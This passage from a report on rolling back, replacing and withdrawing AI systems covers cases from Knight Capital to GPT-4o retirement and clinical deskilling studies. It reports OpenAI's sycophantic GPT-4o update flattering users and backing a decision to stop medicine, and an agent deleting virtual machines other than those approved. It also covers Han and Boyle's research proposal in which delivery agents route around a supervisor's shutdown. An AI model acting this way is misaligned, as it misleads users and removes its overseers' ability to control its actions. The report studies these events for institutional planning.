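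Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method, as Perez describes, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved, so some former users may have gone without it for longer. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts a 19-day suspension and warns businesses not to expect the models to work exactly as before, because the safeguards had changed. A restored model could refuse a request it had answered in June.

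If the invented benefits office had depended on Fable 5 alone, its 18 days' worth of spare hours would have run out at about the time the model returned. Its managers wouldn't have known the return date in advance, so they would have had to start looking for a replacement almost at once. They could have switched to another Claude model, because the June directive covered only two. Switching wouldn't have helped under the February order, which covered every model Anthropic made.

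Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended in June, so few organisations can have cut staff or rewritten procedures around it. The suspension is good evidence of how fast a supplier can withdraw a model, but weak evidence of what happens when an embedded system disappears. The suspension of a model that businesses had used for a year would be more informative.

There are correspondingly few reports of damage. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had lost access to Mythos 5. He linked the loss to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, so it shouldn't be counted as an effect of the June directive, even though it happened in the same weeks. Security teams may have found fewer flaws in their software while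 Mythos 5 was unavailable, but nobody has published a count.

### The two views

Supporters of the component view can point to the Treasury, the Secret Service and StateChat, where staff apparently kept doing the same kinds of work after the model changed. They can also point to Maven, which the military uses for targeting, if Michael is right that Palantir took months to rebuild whatever depended on Claude.

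The Treasury's spokesman called the migration easy only about a week after the order. That was enough time for engineers to install the new tools and get them running, but probably too little to learn whether they were writing code as quickly as before or whether the code had more faults. None of these agencies stated beforehand how much change it would tolerate, which a real test of the component view would require.

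The accounts of lost agents and Excel sheets support the practice view, but less than they seem to, because most engineers would accept that replacing a component causes some temporary disruption. Evidence against the engineers' view would have to show that the work stayed different after people had got used to the new model, and the reports from March are too early to show that.

A better sign of lasting change is that someone now has to choose between models, a task that hardly existed when the Pentagon's classified systems had only one. Michael now says that each model has different strengths depending on the mission, and the Secret Service's chief information officer, Chris Kraft, says the difficulty lies in knowing which model suits which use. Whoever chooses also has to keep up with new releases and answer for the result. Michael thinks the Pentagon should have had several models all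 along, so the new task may be worth the effort. It still changes the routine in a way that people couldn't have predicted from a specification for inputs and outputs.

These agencies mostly replaced Claude instead of removing AI from the work, so their experience doesn't show whether an organisation could stop using such models altogether. Several ordinary questions also remain open, and the public evidence on them is mostly opinion.

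| Outcome | Public evidence | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost in changing over | The Treasury's "easily", and anonymous complaints at the Pentagon | Time per task before, during and after the change |
| Quality of the work | Opposing opinions about Claude, ChatGPT and Grok | Experts marking both models' answers without knowing which is which |
| Errors in military analysis | None | Reviews of past cases, probably classified |
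| Cost of the phase-out | Contract values, which don't include the cost of switching | Staff hours, rebuilding and certification |
| Harm from the June suspension | Its length | Customers' records of failed requests and delayed work |

The Treasury could still do part of this. Software teams normally keep dated records of every code change, so the department could compare how its 100 engineers' speed and number of coding faults changed after March with the same measures for colleagues who never used Claude. Without that comparison group, improvements in the newer models could hide any harm from the switch. The State Department would have more trouble, because a record that someone used StateChat doesn't show whether the translation was right. It would need permission to use Claude so that it could run a sample of old documents through both models and pay translators to grade the results.

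## Going back to an earlier version

The agencies that gave up Claude could only move on to another model, but an institution whose latest update has gone wrong can often return to the earlier version. Going back can be riskier than it seems to staff who have seen the old version work, because some of the data, settings and habits it worked with then will have changed.

### What has to go back together

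A model's results depend on at least six other things. A rollback that restores only the model leaves all six in their newer form.

| Part left in its newer form | What can go wrong once the old model returns |
|---|---|
| Prompt | It contains instructions that correct a different model's mistakes |
| Threshold | The number of flagged cases jumps or collapses |
| Data formats | The old model doesn't recognise codes that came in after its time |
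| Connected software | Another program waits for a field that the old model doesn't produce |
| Written procedures | Staff follow steps for a screen that has disappeared |
| Staff expectations | People keep checking for the newer model's mistakes and miss the old one's |

Suppose the invented benefits office installs the new scoring model, which would flag 9,000 claims a year at the old threshold, so it raises the threshold to bring the number down to 5,000. Two months later the managers find a fault and bring back the old model, but nobody resets the threshold. The office has never used this combination before. The old model gives lower scores, so it now flags only, say, 2,500 claims a year. The investigators run short of work, and wrong claims that the old model used to catch go through. If the managers had reset the threshold but left the new model in place, that combination would also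 have been untried, and the investigators would have faced 9,000 claims a year.

Seven parts that can each be old or new make 2⁷, or 128, combinations, and the office has worked with two of them. Many of the other 126 are probably harmless, but nobody knows which, so it is safer to save the parts together under one date and restore them as a set. A file can't store staff expectations, so managers have to tell people which version they are working with and how it differs from last week's.

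A supplier may retire the parts of an AI system at different times. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its store of reusable prompts and its tools for running tests, but 14 January 2027 for the last GPT-4o versions it offers developers. A customer who kept prompts and tests only on OpenAI's platform would have about six weeks in which they could still use the old model but not their saved prompts and tests.

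### Knight Capital, August 2012

The clearest example of a rollback that made matters worse involved automated trading software, not AI. Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against Knight without the firm admitting or denying the findings.

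1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
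5. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Staff didn't usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them.
6. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares the customers had already received.
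7. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, and now they switched on Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC found that removing the new code had worsened the problem, but it didn't estimate how much of the loss came from the removal.

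The staff's guess was reasonable. The trouble had started straight after an update, which is normally a good reason to go back. But they restored the old code without restoring the flag's old meaning, so the old code received orders marked for the new code. The old code was also a poor choice because nobody had used Power Peg for nine years and it had been broken for seven.

Copying the new code to the eighth server would probably have worked, but only someone who knew the cause would have thought of it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and noted that double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident. An institution that runs a model on several machines can have a program check that they all have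 the same version before work resumes.

Rehearsing a recovery has its own risks. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster test with made-up data and lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk was still using that data on Monday morning.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users posted screenshots of the praise. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

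Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the update based on the positive test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

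The user trial was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and it judged trials partly by the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The testers' vague unease was evidence about the combined changes, which separate tests of each change couldn't provide.

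Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

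Changing the prompt first made sense, but it also meant watching how the new prompt affected the old model. An instruction to hold back praise, written for a flattering model, could make a more balanced one curt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the emergency wording after restoring the old model.

The rollback was otherwise about as easy as a rollback can be. OpenAI controlled every technical part, and the faulty version had been fully in use for only a few days, so people had had little time to get used to it. But restoring the old model could only improve later answers, not undo the results for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

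### GPT-4o withdrawn and brought back

OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o within days of deliberately withdrawing it from ChatGPT. When GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o disappeared from users' accounts without a notice period, and old conversations reopened in the new model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the protests. Around noon the next day, California time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which he also admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

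*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from those days with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described attachment to it, for instance as a companion. Many people also objected to losing the choice itself. One said losing GPT-4o without notice was "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a campaign's hashtag, so the percentages can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

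A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), has the same weakness. It used GPT-4o mini to classify posts with the hashtag up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said nothing else was equivalent.

The GPT-4o service that OpenAI restored was not quite the same as the one it had withdrawn. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. People who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations could therefore select it and still get answers from another model.

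On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though business and education customers could keep it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026). In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. It said newer models had since improved in those respects and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share applied to the 700 million weekly users Willison mentions, it would be about 700,000 people.

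By OpenAI's own account, users' attachment changed its decision, but only kept the model available for six more months. The company has continued to retire popular models since. In November 2026, it confirmed a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while fans complained that GPT-6.2 was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

An institution can't rely on organising a protest to get an earlier version back. Its rollback plan should name an exact version and the date it expires, because the name "GPT-4o" covered several versions. Developers could use the version that ChatGPT ran in 2025 only through a label that always pointed to the latest version. Wu notes that OpenAI removed this label on 17 February 2026 without publishing a fixed copy of the 2025 version. The newest fixed copy dated from November 2024, so developers whose software relied on the 2025 behaviour had nothing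 to return to. OpenAI gave three months' notice before ending the fixed copies, half its usual minimum for general models.

### What an agent has already done

Returning a chatbot to an earlier version changes its future answers, and people can ignore most of the old ones. An AI agent also sends messages, makes payments, deletes files and grants permissions, and the effects of these actions remain after the version responsible is replaced. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* cites two reports claiming that GPT-5.6 Sol irreversibly deleted users' data. OpenAI's documentation describes a comparable case in which a user approved deleting three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software), but the model couldn't find those names and substituted others. Switching back to GPT-5.5 might have prevented more deletions, but it wouldn't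 have recovered any data.

Before giving an agent a new power, an institution can work out what staff could do about a mistake. In the benefits office, the answers might be:

| Agent's action | Can staff undo it? | Can they compensate for it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a payment on hold | Yes, by releasing the money | Yes, for late fees | Missed rent, or worse |
| Gives another program access to files | Yes, by withdrawing access | Rarely | Copies the program has made |
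| Pays the wrong person | Only if the bank can recall it | Yes, by also paying the right person | A loss to the office |
| Asks an employer about a claimant | No | Partly, with a correction and an apology | The employer's suspicion |
| Deletes the only copy of a document | No | Partly, by accepting other evidence | A gap in the file |

Some of these answers depend on preparation. Staff can reverse a deletion if they have a backup, and they can cancel letters if the letters wait a day before going out. If nobody could undo a mistake or make up for it, a person should approve the action first.

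Correcting a faulty version's mistakes can take far longer than rolling it back. Suppose the office's agent wrongly puts payments on hold and writes to employers in 20 cases each working day, and nobody notices for 30 working days. Engineers might restore the previous version in an hour, but reviewers would then have to recheck 600 claims by hand. At 20 minutes each, that would take 200 hours, or 15% of their spare time for the year. They could find those claims only if the office had logged which version took each action.

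When several agents work together, even preventing further harm can be difficult. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery company run by AI agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out the vehicles. At first a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers learn to save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds a region's routes, vehicles enter it anyway, although every agent is doing its assigned job. Rolling the planners back to an earlier version wouldn't help, because the saved routes are in the checkers' memory.

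Han and Boyle's test for whether people can still control such a group has two conditions. An intervention *J* has to satisfy both

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Here Risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still happens, Service is how much useful work continues, and ε and *u* are limits that somebody has to set. The group remains reversible while at least one authorised intervention meets both conditions. If the limits are a 1% risk and 80% of normal deliveries, withholding routes might pass at first, with a 0.5% risk and 90% of deliveries, but fail once the saved routes raise the risk to 40%. Shutting everything down brings the risk to zero but fails the service limit. Checking each vehicle's current authorisation as it leaves could pass, provided the company installed the check before the old method stopped working.

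This kind of reversibility concerns what the agents can do next. Han and Boyle accept that learned knowledge and physical consequences may persist. They argue that stopping needs less evidence than restarting, and suggest giving the two decisions to different people. When a region reopens, the agents should need fresh approval instead of relying on approvals from before the closure. This makes permissions an exception to the advice to restore everything as a set, since a copy saved last month may include access that the institution has since withdrawn for good reason. The paper is a research proposal with no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how often agents find such ways around a restriction.

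### Rollback or forward repair

The alternative to a rollback is a *forward repair*, which fixes the current version but can replace one fault with another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that in the company's tests the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, and that its score on difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Going back would presumably restore both the accuracy and the flattery, so the choice depends on whether the errors or the flattery do users more harm.

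Whether an institution rolls back or repairs the system, it should first hold any unsent messages and payments and save the faulty version as evidence. If neither a rollback nor a repair will be ready soon, the rule for stopping applies in the meantime. The second question in the checklist matters most, because a partial rollback can be worse than the fault.

| Question | Points to rollback | Points to forward repair |
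|---|---|---|
| Did the trouble begin with a known change? | Yes, and the old version does well on today's cases | No, or the old version fails on the same cases |
| Can staff restore everything that changed with the model? | Yes, from a set saved together | No, some parts have expired or belong to others |
| When did the old version last run on current data? | In the past few weeks | Before a change in codes or formats |
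| Can the old version read records made since the update? | Yes | No, and recent cases would drop out |
| What was wrong with the old version? | Faults that staff know and can manage | The fault that the update was meant to cure |
| How well do staff understand the new fault? | They know only which update brought it | They know the cause and can test a small fix |
| How far has the work adapted to the new version? | A few days' use | New procedures, retrained staff or fewer posts |

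## Removing the system and returning the work to people

When an institution has no earlier version worth restoring and no replacement it trusts or can afford, the work goes back to people. Some of them may have forgotten how to do it, and anyone who joined after the system arrived may never have learned. Researchers have seldom been able to observe this. Their most detailed account comes from a Finnish accounting firm, which gave up software much simpler than most of what people now call AI.

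### An accounting firm drops its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of many other companies. Part of that work is fixed-asset accounting, or recording buildings, machines and vehicles and spreading their cost over several years. This is hard in Finland because a company may write off one amount in its accounts and another for tax. If nobody tracks the differences, they pile up and become difficult to trace.

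A program with the pseudonym FAMSyst did nearly all of this work. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the amounts, filled in a report that looked like the tax office's own form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It was rule-based, and its supplier updated the rules when the law changed. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which draws on 18 interviews, says that AccComp used the program for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer account that draws on 25 interviews, says it was seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

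FAMSyst worked well, but managers dropped it in 2015 because they wanted the whole firm on one general accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to working in Excel. They had requested some features, but couldn't request everything they needed because they didn't know everything FAMSyst did. One function they needed, which allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, was left out as a "luxury feature".

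Nobody did the allocation by hand either. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. By then the firm had also lost its best-informed employee, the one "key user" it had relied on to attend outside courses and pass on what they taught. That person was unhappy with the decision and left soon after the switch.

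The remaining accountants studied tax law and the old program's manual. They could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they copied its report forms into Excel and worked backwards from its results. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for the next person. The firm ran workshops, required the accountants to attend outside courses and paid the supplier to help with the hardest cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping disliked now spending most of her time on fixed assets.

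Forgetting explains only part of this. One of the accountants had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand before FAMSyst, so she had little skill to lose. The project team's decision to omit a function would have caused trouble even in a well-practised department, although someone there would probably have noticed sooner. The interviews can't separate these causes. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, they were describing events from memory, and nobody had tested them before or after.

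### Reliance, complacency and skill

From these interviews, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built a model of how reliance and skill loss feed each other. It's a diagram of causes and effects with no numbers in it. In the model, people can make a burdensome task easier in two ways. They can do it attentively until practice makes them quick, or they can hand it to software, which helps immediately. The trouble comes when the second way crowds out the first:

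1. The software works, so people rely on it more.
2. Nothing goes wrong, so they become complacent and pay less attention to the task.
3. They forget what they knew and don't learn what has changed.
4. Doing the task by hand now looks harder than it used to, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

A similar loop involves managers. The firm gets more done with the software, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and skills fall further. AccComp encouraged its accountants to attend courses but didn't require them to, and nobody assessed what they knew.

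The model divides attention into three parts: following what the software does, keeping up with the rules, and checking the results. The accountants at AccComp let all three lapse. They rarely opened the software's built-in explanations. One stopped paying attention during training, expecting the software to handle any new rules, and another pasted the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax agency.

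FAMSyst's reliability helped to cause the problem, because a worse program would have kept the accountants alert. Managers considering a removal can use the three parts as a rough check by asking staff how the system reached a recent result, which rules have changed this year, and when they last corrected an output.

The researchers built the model from AccComp's experience, so that experience can't also confirm it. They discussed the model with other accounting professionals, who found it understandable and relevant to their work. That makes the model more useful, but testing it would require measuring people's skills repeatedly while they used a system.

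### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of these measurements come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

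*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

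This isn't proof that AI deskilled the doctors within three months, although many people have read it that way. The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and the doctors' workload had changed. In the study, they did 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. That is 74% more, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Busier doctors may search less carefully whether or not they have used AI, and the analysis didn't adjust for workload.

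The patients had changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so other differences could remain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

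It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, per examination after the introduction (0.063) as before it (0.062), but the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A Norwegian trial came closer to removing it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

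| Doctors | Before AI | While AI was in use | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% (AI off that day) | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% (AI on) | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% (AI on) | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as they had before using it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after the AI is removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival teams defending their own results.

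The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. A doctor who had begun to overlook only very small growths would also score the same as before. The less experienced doctors had, on average, well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors in that group also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the system was removed.

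Other studies suggest the same as the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, though doctors may simply have improved with time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

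Experienced doctors can probably give up this kind of software without lasting harm to their skills. AccComp's accountants had a much harder time giving up theirs, perhaps because they had stopped doing the calculation themselves, whereas a doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at the screen. The accountants had also relied on their software for seven years, far longer than any of the Norwegian doctors.

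### Italy without ChatGPT

Removing a system suddenly can disrupt work even when nobody has lost any skill. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers who shared their code on GitHub, in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that the Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access to ChatGPT.

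Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two papers are hard to reconcile, and the first paper's estimate of a 50% drop would be more credible if the larger study had also found it.

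ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so few people can have forgotten how to program and few employers can have cut jobs because of it. Like the four-day diary study of chatbot users, the ban provides evidence about the first days after losing a convenient tool, but not about what would happen to a department that had relied on a system for years.

### Predictions of permanent dependence

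Some researchers expect long reliance to become almost impossible to reverse. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, express this in a mathematical model. They let *H* stand for human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* for the share of the work that people hand to AI. Skill then changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The first part of the equation describes learning, which requires practice (1 − D) and depends on how much skill a person already has. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people hand over more work. In another equation, people delegate more when AI outperforms them and when their colleagues delegate.

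In the simulations, skill collapses once the AI's ability passes about 85% of an expert's. People who have lost nearly all their skill (H) then recover extremely slowly, because (H + 0.01) is close to zero. This prediction follows from the assumption that people with little skill learn slowly. Park and colleagues chose the small value of 0.01, which allows for learning from scratch, for example with a teacher or a manual.

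Even on these assumptions, removal looks less hopeless than the paper suggests. Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from complete dependence takes roughly 100/α, but that figure assumes learning continues at its initial pace, which is the slowest. If the AI is gone and *D* stays at zero, learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation shows that a person starting from nothing gets halfway to full skill in about 4.6/α. Suppose a reviewer with half the full skill needs three months to reach 90%. One with no skill would need about nine months, which is a long delay but hardly permanent. Dependence would last only if people learned very slowly or kept handing the work to AI, and removing the system prevents the second.

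The model's link to real skill loss is also weak. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate that reproduces the 21% relative drop in the Polish study. As they acknowledge, anyone can match one drop by adjusting one rate, so the match doesn't test the model. The Polish drop may also have had other causes. Park and colleagues also fitted the equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a stand-in for delegation, but no country gave up the internet, so those scores include no recovery to check the model against.

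AccComp is one case against the strong prediction, because its accountants were recovering within two years. They had old records to copy from and a supplier willing to sell them advice. A firm whose supplier had closed and whose last expert had retired might take much longer. The model is most useful as a reason to find out, before removing the system, who could still teach the work.

### How many people the benefits office needs

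The hypothetical benefits office would lack staff as well as skill. Its five reviewers could clear only 24,000 claims a year by hand, so the backlog would grow by about 1,460 claims a week. Reviewing every claim by hand would take about 21 reviewers, or just over 26 if they were out of practice and needed 25 minutes per claim instead of 20.

Suppose the office switches off the system at once and the 16 extra reviewers start 12 weeks later, fully trained. About 17,500 claims are waiting by then. The office's 21 reviewers can handle 100,800 claims a year, only 800 more than arrive, so they'd need almost 22 years to clear the backlog. The office would need 25 reviewers to clear it in about ten and a half months, and could then go back to 21. Its budget would therefore have to cover four temporary posts as well as the permanent ones.

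If the system is safe enough to keep running for a while, the office can avoid most of the backlog by removing it in stages. Each additional reviewer lets the office take about 6% of its claims off the system.

| Trained reviewers | Share of claims they can check by hand |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 15 | 65% |
| 21 | 100% |

Training may limit how fast the office can return the work to people. Its five reviewers each have about five spare hours a week to teach, if they still know enough to do so. An office that had kept reviewing some claims by hand would have a head start. Retired reviewers could help teach and review claims.

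### Handing back the work

Retraining should begin while the old system still runs. AccComp learned too late that its program did things nobody knew about. In the benefits office, reviewers could reconstruct every step from application to decision for a few dozen past claims, with the supplier present to explain anything they can't account for. The office should also arrange to keep the old results readable and to buy the supplier's advice for a year or so. AccComp needed both, and a supplier may be less helpful once the contract has ended.

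Reviewers can then practise on claims whose correct outcome the office already knows. These should include unusual claims, because people forget rare procedures first and a random sample contains few claims that require them. Temporary staff can start on simple claims while they learn, leaving the difficult ones to experienced reviewers.

The office also needs another way to choose which claims to investigate, because the investigators' queue came from the score. Reviewers will have to refer suspicious claims themselves, at most one in twenty, and will need written criteria for doing so.

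If claims are waiting, somebody must choose which go first. Taking the easy ones first shrinks the queue fastest, but it leaves people with complicated circumstances until last. It would be fairer to start with claimants who have no other income. If the office removed the system because its scores were wrong, sorting the queue by those scores would let the same errors keep affecting claims.

An office that can't hire 16 people will have to offer a reduced service, and managers should decide openly what to reduce. Suppose it can afford 12 reviewers, who have 19,200 hours a year. They could give 60,000 routine renewals a five-minute check and the other 40,000 claims a full review, which would take 18,333 hours in total. More mistakes would get through among the renewals, so the office could spend the remaining 867 hours fully reviewing a random sample of them to estimate how many. The alternative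 would be longer waits for everybody, and for some claimants a late payment does more harm than a slightly wrong one.

For the first few months, a second person should review some of the manual work. Rechecking one claim in ten would take about two more full-time reviewers in an office of 21. But colleagues tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. At AccComp, a second accountant wouldn't have found the missing allocation because none of the accountants knew about it. An outsider, such as an experienced reviewer from another office, should therefore do some of the checking. The office can reduce the checks once its reviewers make few errors on both rare and common claims and have completed a full year, since some of the work comes up only once a year.

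## Records and harms that remain after removal

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office has removed its scoring system and trained enough reviewers to check every claim by hand. Its files still contain the old scores, and some claimants are still repaying money they never owed. Both problems can last for years after the system is gone, and it may be nobody's job to deal with them.

### Six kinds of residue

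Frimpong calls what remains after removal "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds. For each, he gives a question that an auditor could try to answer from records and interviews.

| Kind | Identifying question | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution, whether or not it harmed them? | People entitled to benefits don't apply |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repair today? | Complaints go to a project team that no longer exists |
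| Capability | Could staff do the earlier task competently without the system? | Reviewers need 25 minutes per claim instead of 20 |
| Data | Do current records contain classifications the system produced? | Files still carry the label "high risk" |
| Procedure | Does the work still assume that the system's outputs exist? | A form can't go forward without a score |
| Equity | Do particular people still bear harm from past decisions? | Claimants are still paying off false debts |

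The questions help because some of these problems look alike but need different remedies. If reviewers have kept all their skills but the form still requires a score, training won't help. The office could also compensate every claimant it harmed and still not regain the public's trust.

An institution would want to keep some of what an AI system leaves behind, such as the working relations that Duke's nurses built around Sepsis Watch, although the word "debris" suggests that all of it is harmful.

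Frimpong's evidence is uneven. One of his two cases is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It rated applicants from one to five stars, based on patterns in ten years of hiring. Most of the people hired had been men, and the model learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool after failing to correct this reliably. Recruiters had seen its recommendations and may have picked up some of its bias, but no independent audit or published review shows whether they did.

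Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect at Amazon is an inference. He treats the lack of evidence as informative because it shows how little companies publish about a system once it is gone. That's fair, but Amazon would probably have published just as little if its recruiters had quickly forgotten the tool.

### A protocol for withdrawal

Frimpong also proposes a decommissioning protocol of 13 steps, which fall into four groups:

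1. Managers set out why they are withdrawing the system and sign the decision. They save its outputs, logs and data, and record what people used it for as well as what it was meant for.
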